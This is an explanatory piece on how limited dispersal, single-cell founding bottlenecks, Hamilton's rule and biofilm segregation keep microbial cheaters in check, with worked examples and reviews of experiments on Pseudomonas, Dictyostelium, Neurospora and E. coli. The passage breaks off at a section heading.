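# How spatial structure, limited dispersal and local competition affect the spread of cheaters, from microbes to AI copies

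## What are cheaters, and why does it matter who their neighbours are?

Many organisms make something that helps others of their kind, even though making it reduces their own reproduction. Biologists call such an individual a cooperator. A cheater gains from others' cooperation while contributing less or nothing. In the simplest models, cheaters always outbreed the cooperators they live on, so biologists have to explain why cooperation is common, even among bacteria. A large part of the explanation is spatial and depends on how far offspring travel from their place of birth, how many individuals start a new group, and whether neighbours compete for the same room and food. Most of the experiments use microbes, but researchers have since studied the same question in self-copying computer programs and groups of AI agents.

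"Cooperation" and "cheater" have narrower meanings here than in everyday speech. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, count a trait as cooperation only if natural selection favours it at least partly because it benefits others. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants do not produce dung because beetles eat it, so this is not cooperation. Two strains of bacteria that live on each other's waste are not cooperating either, unless one of them has evolved to make extra waste because of what it gets back. Megan Frederickson, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Toronto, told Careaga, in *Cooperation and Cheating* (2023), that biologists should keep "cheater" for a breakdown in cooperation, so a cheater must have cooperators among its ancestors. A cheating bacterium has lost a gene or carries a broken protein, so it stops making what its ancestors made, without deciding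 to.

### A bacterium that shares its iron

The standard example is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can infect the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. It needs iron, but usable iron is often scarce, so the cells release siderophores, small molecules that bind iron, and take the loaded molecules back in through a receptor. Making one of these siderophores, pyoverdine, slows a cell's growth, but the released molecules drift, and any neighbour with the right receptor can use them. A product like this, which is a burden to make but can be used by neighbours as well as its producer, is called a public good. Some secreted enzymes are also public goods. A mutant that no longer makes pyoverdine but still has the receptor gets its iron by using pyoverdine from neighbours, which grow more slowly because they make it.

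To test whether a product works this way, microbiologists take two strains that differ only in whether they make it, and grow them apart and together. The producers should grow better when the strains are apart, but the non-producers should grow better when they are together, since both strains get the iron and only the producers use resources to make the product. The medium has to be short of iron, or the non-producers have no benefit to exploit. West and Griffin report that, in most cases, growth in biofilms and live infections has confirmed the early results from liquid culture.

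Something similar seems to happen in patients. During a long infection of the cystic fibrosis lung, strains of *P. aeruginosa* gradually stop making siderophores. They probably still need to scavenge iron, because strains that stop making siderophores keep the ability to take them up, and lose it only once all the other strains have stopped production too. The cells then step up a different system, which draws iron from haem, the iron-rich molecule in blood. This system seems to be less efficient than siderophores, but neighbours can't use the iron a cell collects with it.

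### Why cheaters win when everyone mixes

In a well-mixed population, every cell has the same neighbours on average and so receives the same amount of the public good, but only cooperators use resources to produce it. Suppose that in one round of growth a cheater multiplies by 1 + 10x, where x is the share of cooperators around it, and a cooperator multiplies by only 80% of that because it makes siderophores. In a flask that is half cooperators, cheaters grow sixfold and cooperators 4.8-fold. The cooperators' share falls from 50% to 44.4% after one round, and to below 10% after ten.

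The spread of cheaters reduces the growth of the whole flask. Pure cooperators would have grown 8.8-fold per round, while pure cheaters do not grow at all. Cheaters spread anyway, because selection acts on how fast a cell multiplies compared with the cells it is mixed with. Producers also benefit from their own siderophores, but this does not stop cheaters from spreading as long as cheaters benefit more. Cheaters sometimes lose their advantage as they become common and cooperators become rare, and then the two types can persist side by side.

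### Hamilton's rule and what relatedness measures

Bacteria in nature seldom live in a stirred flask. A cell divides, its daughters stay close by, and most of what it secretes goes to its own clone. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when help to relatives pays. His condition, now known to every student of the subject as Hamilton's rule, is

rb > c

where c is what the act costs the actor in offspring, b is what the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Frank (2013) writes it as rB − C > 0, which comes to the same thing. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, put it as a ratio: the benefit must exceed the cost by more than 1/r. A sibling (r = 1/2) must gain more than twice what the helper loses, a cousin (r = 1/8) more than eight times. Within a clone r is 1, and any benefit larger than the cost will do. Biologists call selection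 of this kind kin selection.

Family trees are only a stand-in for what r measures, however. Relatedness is how much likelier than a random member of the population a partner is to carry the actor's gene for the trait. If p is the gene's share in the whole population, and q its share among those whom the cooperators help, then

r = (q − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose that 99% of a population are cooperators and that they help others at random. They help other cooperators 99 times out of 100, but r is zero because each cheater is as likely to be helped as each cooperator. The help increases both groups by the same proportion, so it cannot raise the cooperators' share. Helping also reduces the cooperators' own reproduction, which lowers their share.

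The distinction between relatedness by pedigree and relatedness at a particular gene matters most in a population of identical copies. Suppose one cell in a clone of siderophore producers mutates and stops producing. By pedigree it is still as closely related to its neighbours as cells can be, but it differs from all of them at the gene that controls production. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, noticed this when he asked why clones of free-living cells show so little of the perfect altruism expected at r = 1. He wrote that every other individual has zero relationship to a new mutant at the gene in question, so a selfish mutation gains at once. The damage it does slows its spread only later, and does not stop it.

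So a clone is not inherently protected from cheaters. A single mutation in the siderophore gene can produce a cheater in one generation, while clone-mates diverge much more slowly across their genes as a whole. Hamilton calculated that, at a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 per gene per generation, they would take well over 30,000 generations to become only as closely related as full siblings. What happens after a cheater appears depends on where its descendants end up. If they scatter among producers, each has plenty of siderophores to take. If they stay together, cheaters soon have mostly cheaters for neighbours, and relatedness at the siderophore gene is high again.

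Experiments that control relatedness have matched the rule's predictions. Researchers mix producers with non-producers, then keep some populations at high relatedness and others at low, for instance by varying how many cells start each new culture. West and Griffin describe a very repeatable pattern in which cooperators eliminate cheaters at high relatedness and the reverse happens at low relatedness. Genetic studies suggest an average r of about 0.8 for wild *P. aeruginosa* and the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*.

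### How cooperators can lose in every group and still gain

Cooperators can spread in this way even though cheaters outgrow them in any group containing both. We can see this by applying the growth rates from the flask above to two separate groups of 100 cells. Group A begins with 90 cooperators and 10 cheaters. Because it has so many producers, its cheaters grow tenfold and its cooperators eightfold. Group B begins with 10 cooperators and 90 cheaters, and its cheaters grow only twofold and its cooperators 1.6-fold.

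| | Cooperators | Cheaters | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Group A, after | 720 | 100 | 87.8% |
| Group B, before | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Group B, after | 16 | 180 | 8.2% |
| Both together, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both together, after | 736 | 280 | 72.4% |

The cooperators' share falls within both group A and group B, but rises from 50% to 72.4% overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens because group A, where cooperators were common, grew much more than group B, so most of the cells at the end come from group A.

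A formula separates the two forces at work:

(average growth of the groups) × (change in the overall share) = (covariance between a group's growth and its initial share of cooperators) + (average of each group's growth times the change in share inside it)

Here the groups grow 8.2-fold and 1.96-fold, an average of 5.08-fold. The covariance term, +1.248, is the gain from cooperative groups growing larger. The other term, −0.108, is the loss to cheaters inside the groups. Their sum, 1.14, divided by 5.08 gives the rise of 22.4 percentage points.

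Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. A random member of a cooperator's group (counting the cooperator itself) is a cooperator with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, against 0.5 in the whole population, so r = (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64. A straight-line fit to the growth of all 200 cells gives a cost of being a cooperator (c) of 1.2 and a benefit of having only cooperators in the group, rather than none, (b) of 9. So rb is 5.76, well above c. If both groups had started with equal numbers of cooperators and cheaters, r would have been zero and the cooperators would have fallen to 44.4%, as in the flask. West and Griffin regard the group-by-group calculation as a different way of doing the same mathematics, and in this example it plainly is. Some biologists, however, call it "group selection" and treat it as a rival to kin selection.

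Chuang et al. (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, produced the effect in living cells. They engineered two strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* rather than using natural strains, which may already have evolved some protection against non-producers. The producers made a signal molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for antibiotic resistance. The non-producers had the same resistance gene but made no signal, so they depended on their neighbours' signal when the antibiotic was present. A fluorescent marker in the producers let the team count the two types.

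In 21 trials, they used the antibiotic to grow mixtures with different proportions of producers for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers grew faster than producers within each mixture, but mixtures that started with more producers became larger (correlation 0.988). They then pooled ten of the mixed cultures from each trial. In the 19 trials where they measured the pool, the producers' overall share had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

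The effect disappears if the cultures grow until they can grow no further, because one that began with 20% producers then ends up about as large as one that began with 80%. The groups must also differ in composition, and pooling removes those differences, so something has to recreate them each time. Chuang et al. did this by diluting the pool until each new culture began with two or three cells on average, few enough for chance to make some groups all producers and others all non-producers. Over five rounds, producers went from 10% of the population to more than 95%. The experiment confirms that the arithmetic holds for real cells, but the experimenters did the pooling and reseeding, which leaves open how often anything in nature regroups bacteria in a way that helps producers. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system*,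 later took on the harder task of measuring and controlling the quantities in Hamilton's rule.

### Staying near home

In nature, the simplest reason similar individuals end up near each other is that offspring do not move far. Hamilton called a population "viscous" if its members cannot or tend not to move far from where they were born, so that relatives are concentrated around each individual. Limited dispersal of this kind is now usually called population viscosity. In a viscous population, even indiscriminate help goes mostly to relatives, so individuals can favour kin without recognising them. Hamilton expected "giving-traits" to be most common in the most viscous species and uninhibited competition to prevail in the species that mix most freely. He called these indications rough because his model assumed random mating, which does not occur in a viscous population.

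The same paper also gave a reason for doubt. Hamilton considered a population divided into batches of fixed size, each with a fixed local supply of whatever its members need to reproduce. The fitter types in a good batch then can't make full use of their advantage, and selection slows down, to half its speed in the extreme case where individuals compete in pairs. By 1971 he was more pessimistic. *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment* (Taylor, 1992) quotes his later verdict that a population without long-range migration, and without "elastic expansion" from its thriving areas, is "rather hostile to altruism". Elastic expansion means that the environment can make room for the extra offspring that cooperation produces, which doesn't happen in cultures that have stopped growing.

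Taylor's own example is a field of plants, one at each point of a grid, whose seeds fall only on neighbouring points. A plant that helps its neighbour set more seed is helping a relative, which favours helping. But the extra seeds compete for places with the helper's own seeds and those of its other relatives, and each place holds only one plant. When seeds travel shorter distances, neighbours are more closely related, but their offspring also compete more intensely. Taylor calls the first effect genetic closeness, which encourages altruism, and the second competitive closeness, which discourages it. In the simplest version of his model, with identical sites and no room to expand, the two effects cancel exactly.

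## How does founding a group from one or a few cells keep cheaters rare?

Limited dispersal puts relatives side by side, but in Taylor's field of plants it also makes them compete for the same places. Relatives can also end up together because they all descend from the same few founders, which may have travelled a long way. Biologists call this small number of founders a founding bottleneck. The narrowest bottleneck is a single cell, and most animals and plants pass through it in every generation, as a fertilised egg.

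### What the number of founders changes

Suppose 5% of a large, well-mixed population are cheaters, and n cells drawn at random found each new group. A group is free of cheaters only if all n founders are cooperators, which happens with probability 0.95ⁿ. With one founder, 95% of groups have no cheaters. With ten founders, 60% have none, and with a hundred, only 0.6% have none, so almost every group contains cheaters and the groups have similar proportions of them.

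The number of founders also sets the relatedness within the group. Pick a cooperator from a fully grown group, then pick a second cell from the same group. If all the founders left equally many descendants, the two cells come from the same founder with probability 1/n, and the second is then a cooperator too. Otherwise it comes from another founder, and it is a cooperator with probability p, the cooperators' share of the whole population. The expected share of cooperators in a cooperator's group is therefore

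q = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)p

and the formula for relatedness, r = (q − p) / (1 − p), reduces to

r = 1/n

This holds when cells have one copy of each gene, as bacteria do, and the founders are picked at random. If the founders are already relatives, or if one of them leaves most of the descendants, r is higher than 1/n.

The table applies this to the invented siderophore producers of the previous section, with the same growth rates as in the flask.

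| Founders (n) | Relatedness (1/n) | Groups with no cheaters | Cooperators' share of a cheater's group, on average | Average growth of cheaters | Average growth of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 0% | 1.0-fold | 8.8-fold |
| 4 | 0.25 | 81% | 71% | 8.1-fold | 8.5-fold |
| 10 | 0.1 | 60% | 86% | 9.6-fold | 8.4-fold |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.6% | 94% | 10.4-fold | 8.4-fold |

In a group founded by a single cell, a cheater has only other cheaters around it and does not grow. Cooperators still do slightly better than cheaters with four founders, but cheaters do better with five or more. This threshold would change if making the siderophore slowed growth more or if the siderophore helped more. Founding groups from few cells works by making mixed groups rare and leaving cheaters in groups that produce little. This helps cooperators only if the groups that grow more also supply more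 of the next round's founders, as they did when Chuang et al. pooled their cultures.

### Cheaters that arise after the founding

A bottleneck does not stop mutation, so a group that grows from one cooperator is still open to the new mutants that worried Hamilton.

Suppose a cell mutates into a cheater when the group has doubled ten times and contains 1,024 cells. If the mutant's descendants grow no faster than the other cells, they will make up about 0.1% of the finished group. If single cells then found the new groups, about one new group in a thousand will consist entirely of cheaters and do badly. If 100 cells found each group instead, about 9% of the new groups will contain at least one cheater, usually with 99 cooperators to exploit.

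When each group grows from a single cell, a new cheater can exploit cooperators only until the group next reproduces, after which its descendants and the cooperators are in separate groups. The damage it can do before then depends on how often cheater mutations occur and how many times the cells divide between foundings, both of which biologists have measured in an amoeba.

### Relatedness in a wild amoeba

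The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* forms a many-celled body by gathering separate cells instead of growing from one cell. Its amoebae live singly in soil and eat bacteria. When the food runs out, thousands of them crawl together into a slug, which turns into a fruiting body, a thin stalk with a ball of spores at the top. Between a fifth and a quarter of the cells die to build the stalk. The others become spores, which the stalk lifts off the ground so that they can travel to new food. A cheater strain puts more than its share of cells into the spores and less into the stalk. The cells that gather could belong to many different clones, so the life cycle alone does not guarantee high relatedness.

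Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007), in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, measured relatedness in wild fruiting bodies collected at a field station in Virginia, mostly from deer dung. They identified the clone of 1,039 single spores from 75 fruiting bodies. In 69 of the 75, all the tested spores came from one clone. Average relatedness was 0.975, which is what the 1/n formula gives for about 1.03 founders. They tested another 88 fruiting bodies whole and found that 77% were clonal and relatedness was at least 0.86. Relatedness is only about 0.52 among amoebae that share 0.2 grams of soil.

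To test whether relatedness this high would stop a real cheater, the team used a laboratory mutant called *fbxA*⁻, which lacks one working gene. On its own, the mutant makes few or no spores. When mixed with normal amoebae, it produced more than its share of the spores at every proportion tested, up to 75% mutants. The two strains grew equally fast while feeding, so the mutant must have gained its advantage during the social stage. But the more mutants a mixture contained, the fewer spores it produced in total.

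Gilbert and colleagues then estimated how related the cells must be to stop the mutant from spreading. When a cheater is very rare in the whole population, its relatedness to its group equals the share of cheaters in that group, so a mutant in a group that is 25% mutants is in the same position as a rare invader at a relatedness of 0.25. At about that point, the mutant's advantage in the spores and the loss of total output cancelled, so the mutant should be unable to invade a population with a relatedness above 0.25. The estimate comes from single rounds of mixing, and the experiment did not track whether the mutant spread or died out over generations. But 0.975 is so far above 0.25 that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were well off.

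The team also had a more general argument, which does not depend on one mutant. A normal cell in a clonal fruiting body has a 75% chance of becoming a spore. A cheater that always avoids the stalk can raise this to 100% at most, a gain of one third, and it gets the gain only in mixed fruiting bodies. If a cheater finds itself alone with its own clone in a fraction c of cases, and loses a fraction k of its reproduction there, it can spread only when

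k < (1 − c) / 3c

If 92% of fruiting bodies are clonal, a cheater can spread only if the share of spore production it loses when alone (k) is below about 3%. If 77% are clonal, the limit is 10%, and even at the edge of the statistical uncertainty, Gilbert and colleagues put it at 16.6%. A mutant that can hardly make spores alone loses far more than that. Gilbert and colleagues also grew 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies, and every one developed normally.

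Strassmann and Queller's *Challenges in multicellularity solvable with studies of social amoebae* lists three causes of the high relatedness within amoeba groups: amoebae are often sparse, a spreading colony separates into patches that each contain one clone, and cells recognise their own kind by a pair of surface proteins.

### Twenty-four lines of amoebae without that protection

In *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient to maintain multicellularity in Dictyostelium* (2011), Kuzdzal-Fick, Fox and colleagues from the same research group later let the amoebae evolve without high relatedness. They started 24 lines from a single clone. In each round they let the amoebae feed and form fruiting bodies, collected the spores, mixed them thoroughly and put about a million on a fresh plate, so each new cheater again found itself among cooperators. After 31 rounds, or about 290 cell generations,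 they mixed each line with its ancestor and counted the spores. By Strassmann and Queller's count, 18 of the 24 lines cheated the ancestor. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer make a fruiting body by themselves, and in the worst line 69% could not. Biologists call such a strain an obligate cheater if it gets its spores by exploiting others.

The other half of the argument depends on how often such mutants arise. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* describes how the team measured this by growing 90 more lines and, at each transfer, carrying over one amoeba picked at random. They never let the amoebae fruit, so a mutation that destroyed fruiting would not have put its carrier at a disadvantage and would have stayed in the line. After almost a thousand generations, none of the 90 lines had lost the ability to fruit.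 By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero cases in roughly 90,000 chances puts the rate below about 1 in 30,000 per cell generation.

The team used this limit and the strength of selection for cheaters to calculate that a colony grown from one cell could keep dividing for 100 generations or more before cheaters became a problem. A hundred doublings would turn one cell into about 10³⁰ cells, far more than any animal has. They concluded that even an amoeba colony the size of a blue whale would be safe if each new colony began with one cell. The calculation does not apply directly to whales, whose cells have their own mutation rates and ways to cheat.

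Single-cell stages may have evolved for reasons other than controlling cheaters. Starting from one cell also exposes harmful mutations to selection, and a complex body may be easier to build if all its cells carry the same genes. Strassmann and Queller point out that social amoebae are about as old a group as animals but have changed far less in form. They ask, without testing the idea, whether conflict between clones has held the amoebae back.

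### Were the mutants really cheating?

The amoebae that lost the ability to fruit might have spread in the laboratory simply because they were better at eating bacteria. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, sequenced DNA from the frozen lines and found 38 single-letter changes in 29 genes. Twenty-eight of those genes had one change each, while *grlG* had ten, along with five larger rearrangements. The *grlG* mutations were spread over 14 of the 24 lines. None of the ten single-letter changes was silent, and four cut the protein short. Because the same gene broke independently in so many lines, selection almost certainly favoured breaking it.

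Mutations in the gene are only partly linked to the loss of fruiting. In lines with mutations in the first half of the gene, 55 of the 62 clones that could not fruit carried the mutation, compared with 1 of the 27 that could. Mutations in the second half also became common but were not associated with the loss of fruiting, and Walker and colleagues could not say why. Some earlier work suggested that the gene's protein helps amoebae find bacteria, which would fit the suspicion that the mutants were better hunters.

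The researchers therefore looked at a parallel experiment in which the amoebae never reached the social stage. Lines from three wild strains had also lived thoroughly mixed for 30 rounds, but the experimenters moved them to fresh plates every 48 hours, before they could form fruiting bodies. Among some 2,000 clones, none had entirely lost the ability to fruit, and about 3% made misshapen fruiting bodies. If the mutants had been better at feeding, they should have spread here too. The comparison is imperfect because the first experiment used a laboratory strain and the second used wild ones, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain without some advantage in the social stage. Walker and colleagues also count 19 lines that cheated their ancestor, one more than Strassmann and Queller count.

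Obligate cheaters may also limit their own success. *Shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success* (2024) proposes that shorter stalks make them do worse, even when they have partners to exploit.

### A fungus that undoes its own bottleneck

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, let the bread mould *Neurospora crassa* evolve at high and low relatedness under otherwise equal conditions. The amoeba experiments had instead compared evolution at low relatedness with a measurement of the mutation rate. The mould grows as a web of branching threads. When threads from different colonies meet, they can fuse, and their nuclei then mix freely. Some of the growth goes into threads that feed and support the colony, and some into spores. A cheating nucleus gets into more than its share of the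 spores while contributing less to the threads.

Bastiaans and colleagues began each round of both treatments with single spores, spread so densely that the young colonies soon touched. In eight lines they used a normal strain, whose colonies fused into one large colony. In the other eight they used a mutant that cannot fuse, so each spore grew into a separate colony that had to live off what its own nuclei produced. They transferred 1% of the spores to a new tube in each of 31 rounds, which amounted to at least 205 generations.

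Spore production fell in all eight lines that could fuse, on average to a third of the ancestor's, but did not change significantly in the lines that could not. Each of these eight lines contained at least one type that made far fewer spores alone than the ancestor did. When the researchers mixed such types with the ancestor at a ratio of one to nine, most of them increased their share, mainly by reducing the ancestor's spore production, with little increase in their own.

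A founding bottleneck therefore protects against cheaters only if the descendants of one founder stay apart from those of others until the group has reproduced. Each spore in the fusing lines had passed through a single-founder stage, so relatedness should have been at its maximum. Fusion then mixed the founders' descendants again before selection could act on each colony separately. In nature, *Neurospora* largely keeps different founders' descendants apart because its colonies carry recognition genes that restrict fusion to close relatives.

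The mutant strain could have differed from the normal one in other ways, so Bastiaans and colleagues also let three evolved types, two of them cheaters, compete with an ancestor they could not fuse with. The cheaters lost their advantage but did not fall behind the ancestor. They should have fallen behind, because when grown alone one made about 64 times fewer spores than the ancestor and the other about seven times fewer. They were probably still taking something from their neighbours, perhaps enzymes that leak out of the threads or the contents of cells that die when incompatible threads touch.

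This might also explain why low-yielding types appeared even in three of the eight lines that could not fuse. They made up 4%, 12% and 48% of spores after 31 rounds, and 10%, 28% and 53% after 41. The researchers did not test whether these types cheat, and the low yields were statistically significant only by the less strict of two tests. But if they do cheat, high relatedness within a colony gives little protection when colonies are packed together and the public good leaks between them.

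Ten rounds later, cheaters had taken over completely in only one of the eight fusing lines. In the other seven they made up between 5% and 38%. In one of these lines, the researchers found that the cheater had an advantage only while it was rare.

### Bottlenecks of a thousand cells and more

An experiment with bacteria found that a bottleneck can have an effect even when it lets through far more than a handful of cells, although the 1/n formula suggests it would do little at that size. When *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows in an unshaken vial of broth, some mutants overproduce a sticky polymer that binds the cells to each other and to the glass. They form a self-supporting mat at the surface, where oxygen is plentiful (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Evolution of multicellularity*). Making the polymer slows growth, and further mutations produce cheaters that live in the mat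 without contributing to it. *Evolution of cooperation and conflict in experimental bacterial populations* (Rainey and Rainey, 2003) had reported that such cheaters arise in clonal mats and weaken them.

Brockhurst (2007), in *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms*, started populations from four separate mat-forming strains. Every four days he broke up the mats, mixed the contents of each vial and moved a sample to a fresh one. He used six sample sizes, from about a thousand cells to about 100 million. After 16 days, populations transferred in larger samples had a higher share of cheaters (P = 0.027). The effect was modest. Sample size accounted for about 15% of the variation between populations, and founding strain for about 34%.

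Brockhurst attributes the result to relatedness, but that can hardly be the reason. Relatedness among n random founders is 1/n, so it is already only 0.001 with a thousand founders, and increasing the number to 100 million should make almost no difference. He also moved each population into its own new vial, so mats with fewer cheaters could not found more vials than the rest. A likelier explanation is that small samples lose new mutants by chance. If one cell in 100,000 is a cheater, a sample of a thousand cells will contain no cheaters 99 times out of 100, while a sample of 100 million will carry over about a thousand. Once lost, cheaters have to arise again before they can spread. Chance removes cheaters this way only while they are very rare, whereas founding from a single cell also separates common cheaters from cooperators.

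The same kind of loss could also help keep bacteria cooperating inside a patient, including in ways that make them harmful. Brockhurst notes that one or a few cells often start an infection, and that the immune system and antibiotics then cut the numbers down again.

### Taking the founders from one place or from many

Founders can be numerous and still closely related if they all come from the same spot. Inglis, Ryu and colleagues tested this in *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity in synthetic lifecycles?* (2017), treating each plate of social amoebae as one organism. They bred a cheater that could not fruit alone and mixed it at 1% with its ancestor. On half the plates they put a drop in the centre and let the amoebae spread outwards, which sorts a colony into patches of single clones. On the other half they spread the cells evenly. After a week they took 16 spore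 heads from each plate to start the next one, either all from one spot or from 16 spots around a circle. Each of the four combinations had six plates and went through five cycles of growth.

When the founders came from one spot, the cheater failed to spread, regardless of how the plate had been seeded. When they came from 16 spots and the cells had started out evenly spread, the cheater increased on four of the six plates. When they came from 16 spots and the cells had started in a central drop, relatedness should have been intermediate, but the cheater surprisingly increased on all six plates, and by more than in any other combination.

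Inglis and colleagues traced this to a second trait of their mutant, which they had not bred for: it grew slightly faster than its ancestor. A colony spreading from the centre gives a faster strain more generations in which to get ahead, and the strain that reaches the edge first blocks the others from fresh food. Clustering together protects cooperators from a cheater that needs them, but it does not hinder a strain that simply grows faster.

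It is less clear why taking the founders from one spot worked so well. With cheaters at 1%, a single spot on the plate may have missed them by chance. Or the experimenters may have had to move away from patches where cheaters were common, because these had too few fruiting bodies to collect. Six plates per treatment are too few to tell which explanation is right. Only two of the nine non-fruiting clones that Inglis and colleagues isolated in the breeding stage turned out to cheat, while 75% of the few non-fruiters tested from the lines of Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues did. Counting clones that cannot fruit is thus an unreliable way to count cheaters, including in the other amoeba experiments.

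### When cheating does not decide who wins

In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) had expected cheaters to do well at low relatedness, but the results were more complicated. They started 24 populations from equal numbers of spores of eight wild strains of the amoeba. In twelve, they put only 500 spores on each plate, so neighbours mostly came from the same spore, and relatedness within fruiting bodies was 0.82. In the other twelve, they used 50,000 spores, and relatedness was 0.31. After ten rounds of growth and fruiting, the same strain predominated in all twelve high-relatedness populations. In every low-relatedness population, that strain shared the plates with the same two others.

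Relatedness evidently mattered, since the results were so repeatable, but the three winners had not won by cheating. When Saxer and colleagues mixed each of them with the five losing strains, none increased its share of the spores, and if anything their shares fell slightly. The winners all made many spores or started fruiting early, but these traits did not explain why two of the three succeeded only at low relatedness. The plates with fewer spores also went through about 20 cell divisions per round, compared with 13 on the other plates. The researchers found no sign that this caused the difference in results, but they could not rule it out.

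This only appears to contradict the results of Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues, in whose lines cheaters spread repeatedly. Those lines ran for about 290 generations and produced new mutants that could not survive alone, whereas Saxer and colleagues began with eight wild strains that could all fruit by themselves. Relatedness in the wild is so high that selection should already have removed any cheater with a large handicap.

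The strain that took over at high relatedness did cheat one of the other two winners, getting more than its share of spores when the two were paired, but it also did well alone. Gilbert and colleagues calculated that a cheater that loses nothing among its own kind can spread even when nearly all fruiting bodies are clonal. Walker and colleagues report that geneticists have found over 100 amoeba genes whose loss seems to produce cheaters that can still fruit alone. A founding bottleneck doesn't stop these strains, but they threaten cooperation much less than cheaters that can't fruit alone, because they still build stalks when they have nobody to exploit.

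## How does growth in biofilms and colonies separate cheaters from cooperators?

Many groups of microbes start from thousands of cells of several lineages, so a founding bottleneck doesn't protect them from cheaters. But most of these groups aren't well mixed, because microbes often live in biofilms. A biofilm is a dense community of microbes, usually embedded in a matrix of sticky polymers that the cells secrete. It can float or cling to a surface, as dental plaque does. Nadell, Drescher and Foster point out in *Spatial Structure, Cooperation, and Competition in Biofilms* that cells in a biofilm often can't move far, so clone-mates tend to stay together.

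Growth can therefore sort cooperators and cheaters into patches that each descend from one or a few cells, even if the two types start out thoroughly mixed. Biologists call this lineage segregation. How much it helps cooperators depends on how wide the patches become and how far the public good travels.

### How a mixed colony sorts itself

Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, mixed two strains of *E. coli* that differed only in their fluorescent labels and let the mixture grow into a colony. As the colony spread, the colours separated into sectors, like slices of a cake. The strains were equally fit, and the sectors came from chance events in a thin band of cells at the colony's edge.

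The edge matters because food reaches the colony from outside, and the outermost cells use up most of it. Cells further in get too little to divide, so a lineage that falls behind the edge stops growing. If a stretch of edge has room for ten dividing cells, each from a different lineage, then in each round of division some leave two descendants at the edge and others leave none. A lineage with no cells left at the edge can't get back there, so after enough rounds a single lineage occupies the whole stretch. If all ten grow equally fast, each has a one in ten chance of being that lineage. Biologists call this kind of random change genetic drift.

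The patches widen as the colony spreads. The boundaries between them wander sideways, and when two boundaries meet, they annihilate, according to the American Physical Society. The patch between them then no longer reaches the colony's edge, and the patches on either side close over it.

Drift at the edge thus has an effect similar to that of a founding bottleneck, but it doesn't require a small founding group. In their review, Nadell and colleagues list such sectors in colonies of *E. coli*, *B. subtilis*, *P. aeruginosa*, baker's yeast and the social amoeba *D. discoideum*.

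### What makes the patches wide or narrow

In *Emergence of Spatial Structure in Cell Groups and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nadell, Foster and Xavier (2010) used a computer simulation to find out when lineages in a colony separate and when they stay mixed. Each simulated cell was a disc that took up nutrients, grew, divided and pushed its neighbours aside. The simulations started with randomly scattered red and blue cells that differed only in colour.

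When nutrients were plentiful, cells grew throughout the colony and the colours stayed mixed. With a moderate supply, the colours separated into sectors behind a smooth front. With a sparse supply, the front broke up into towers separated by gaps, and each tower seemed to descend from one cell. Towers form because any bump in the front reaches into liquid with more nutrients, so the cells on it keep growing while the cells in the hollows starve.

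What matters is the depth of the layer in which cells are still growing. Nadell and colleagues combined everything that affects this depth into one number:

δ = √(GDY / μρh²)

G is the concentration of nutrients in the surrounding liquid, D is how fast the nutrients diffuse, and Y is how much cell mass a unit of nutrient yields. μ is the cells' maximum growth rate, ρ is how densely they are packed, and h is the thickness of the still liquid that nutrients must diffuse through to reach them. A small δ means a thin growing layer. More nutrients or faster diffusion feeds cells deeper in the colony, while faster growth or denser packing uses up the nutrients nearer the surface.

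Nadell and colleagues changed δ by varying the nutrient supply, the speed of diffusion or the growth rate. Lowering δ always separated the lineages more, whichever of the three they varied. They estimate that a tenfold change in a single factor, such as nutrient supply or growth rate, can turn a mixed colony into a strongly sorted one. The simulations left out currents that tear at a biofilm and cells that move under their own power.

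Cheaters and cooperators also separate more when a colony starts from fewer cells, as van Gestel, Weissing and colleagues (2014) found with *B. subtilis* in *Density of founder cells affects spatial pattern formation and cooperation*. The bacterium secretes a slime of long sugar molecules, which helps a colony spread towards fresh food. Making slime takes resources, and the slime can carry along neighbours that make none. The team simulated colonies that began with 5 to 500 cells, about half of them slime producers, and stopped each simulation at about 1,500 cells. With 5 founders, each leaves 300 descendants on average, enough to form a large cluster before it touches the next one. With 500 founders, each leaves only three, so producers and non-producers are still side by side at the end.

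The producers won in simulations with few founder cells and lost in those with many. The review *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* reports similar results in living biofilms. When researchers started with fewer cells, the strains separated more and the non-producers exploited the producers less. Founder density matters mainly because colonies stop growing. If the simulated colonies had kept spreading, the strains would eventually have separated even from a crowded start.

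Another review, *Mechanisms driving spatial distribution of residents in colony biofilms*, reports that segregation increases in a variety of species when founder cells are sparser. In *Founder cell configuration drives competitive outcome within colony biofilms*, Eigentler, Kalamara and colleagues (2022) combined a mathematical model with experiments and found that where the founders land also affects the outcome of competition.

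### Patches of cells that crawl

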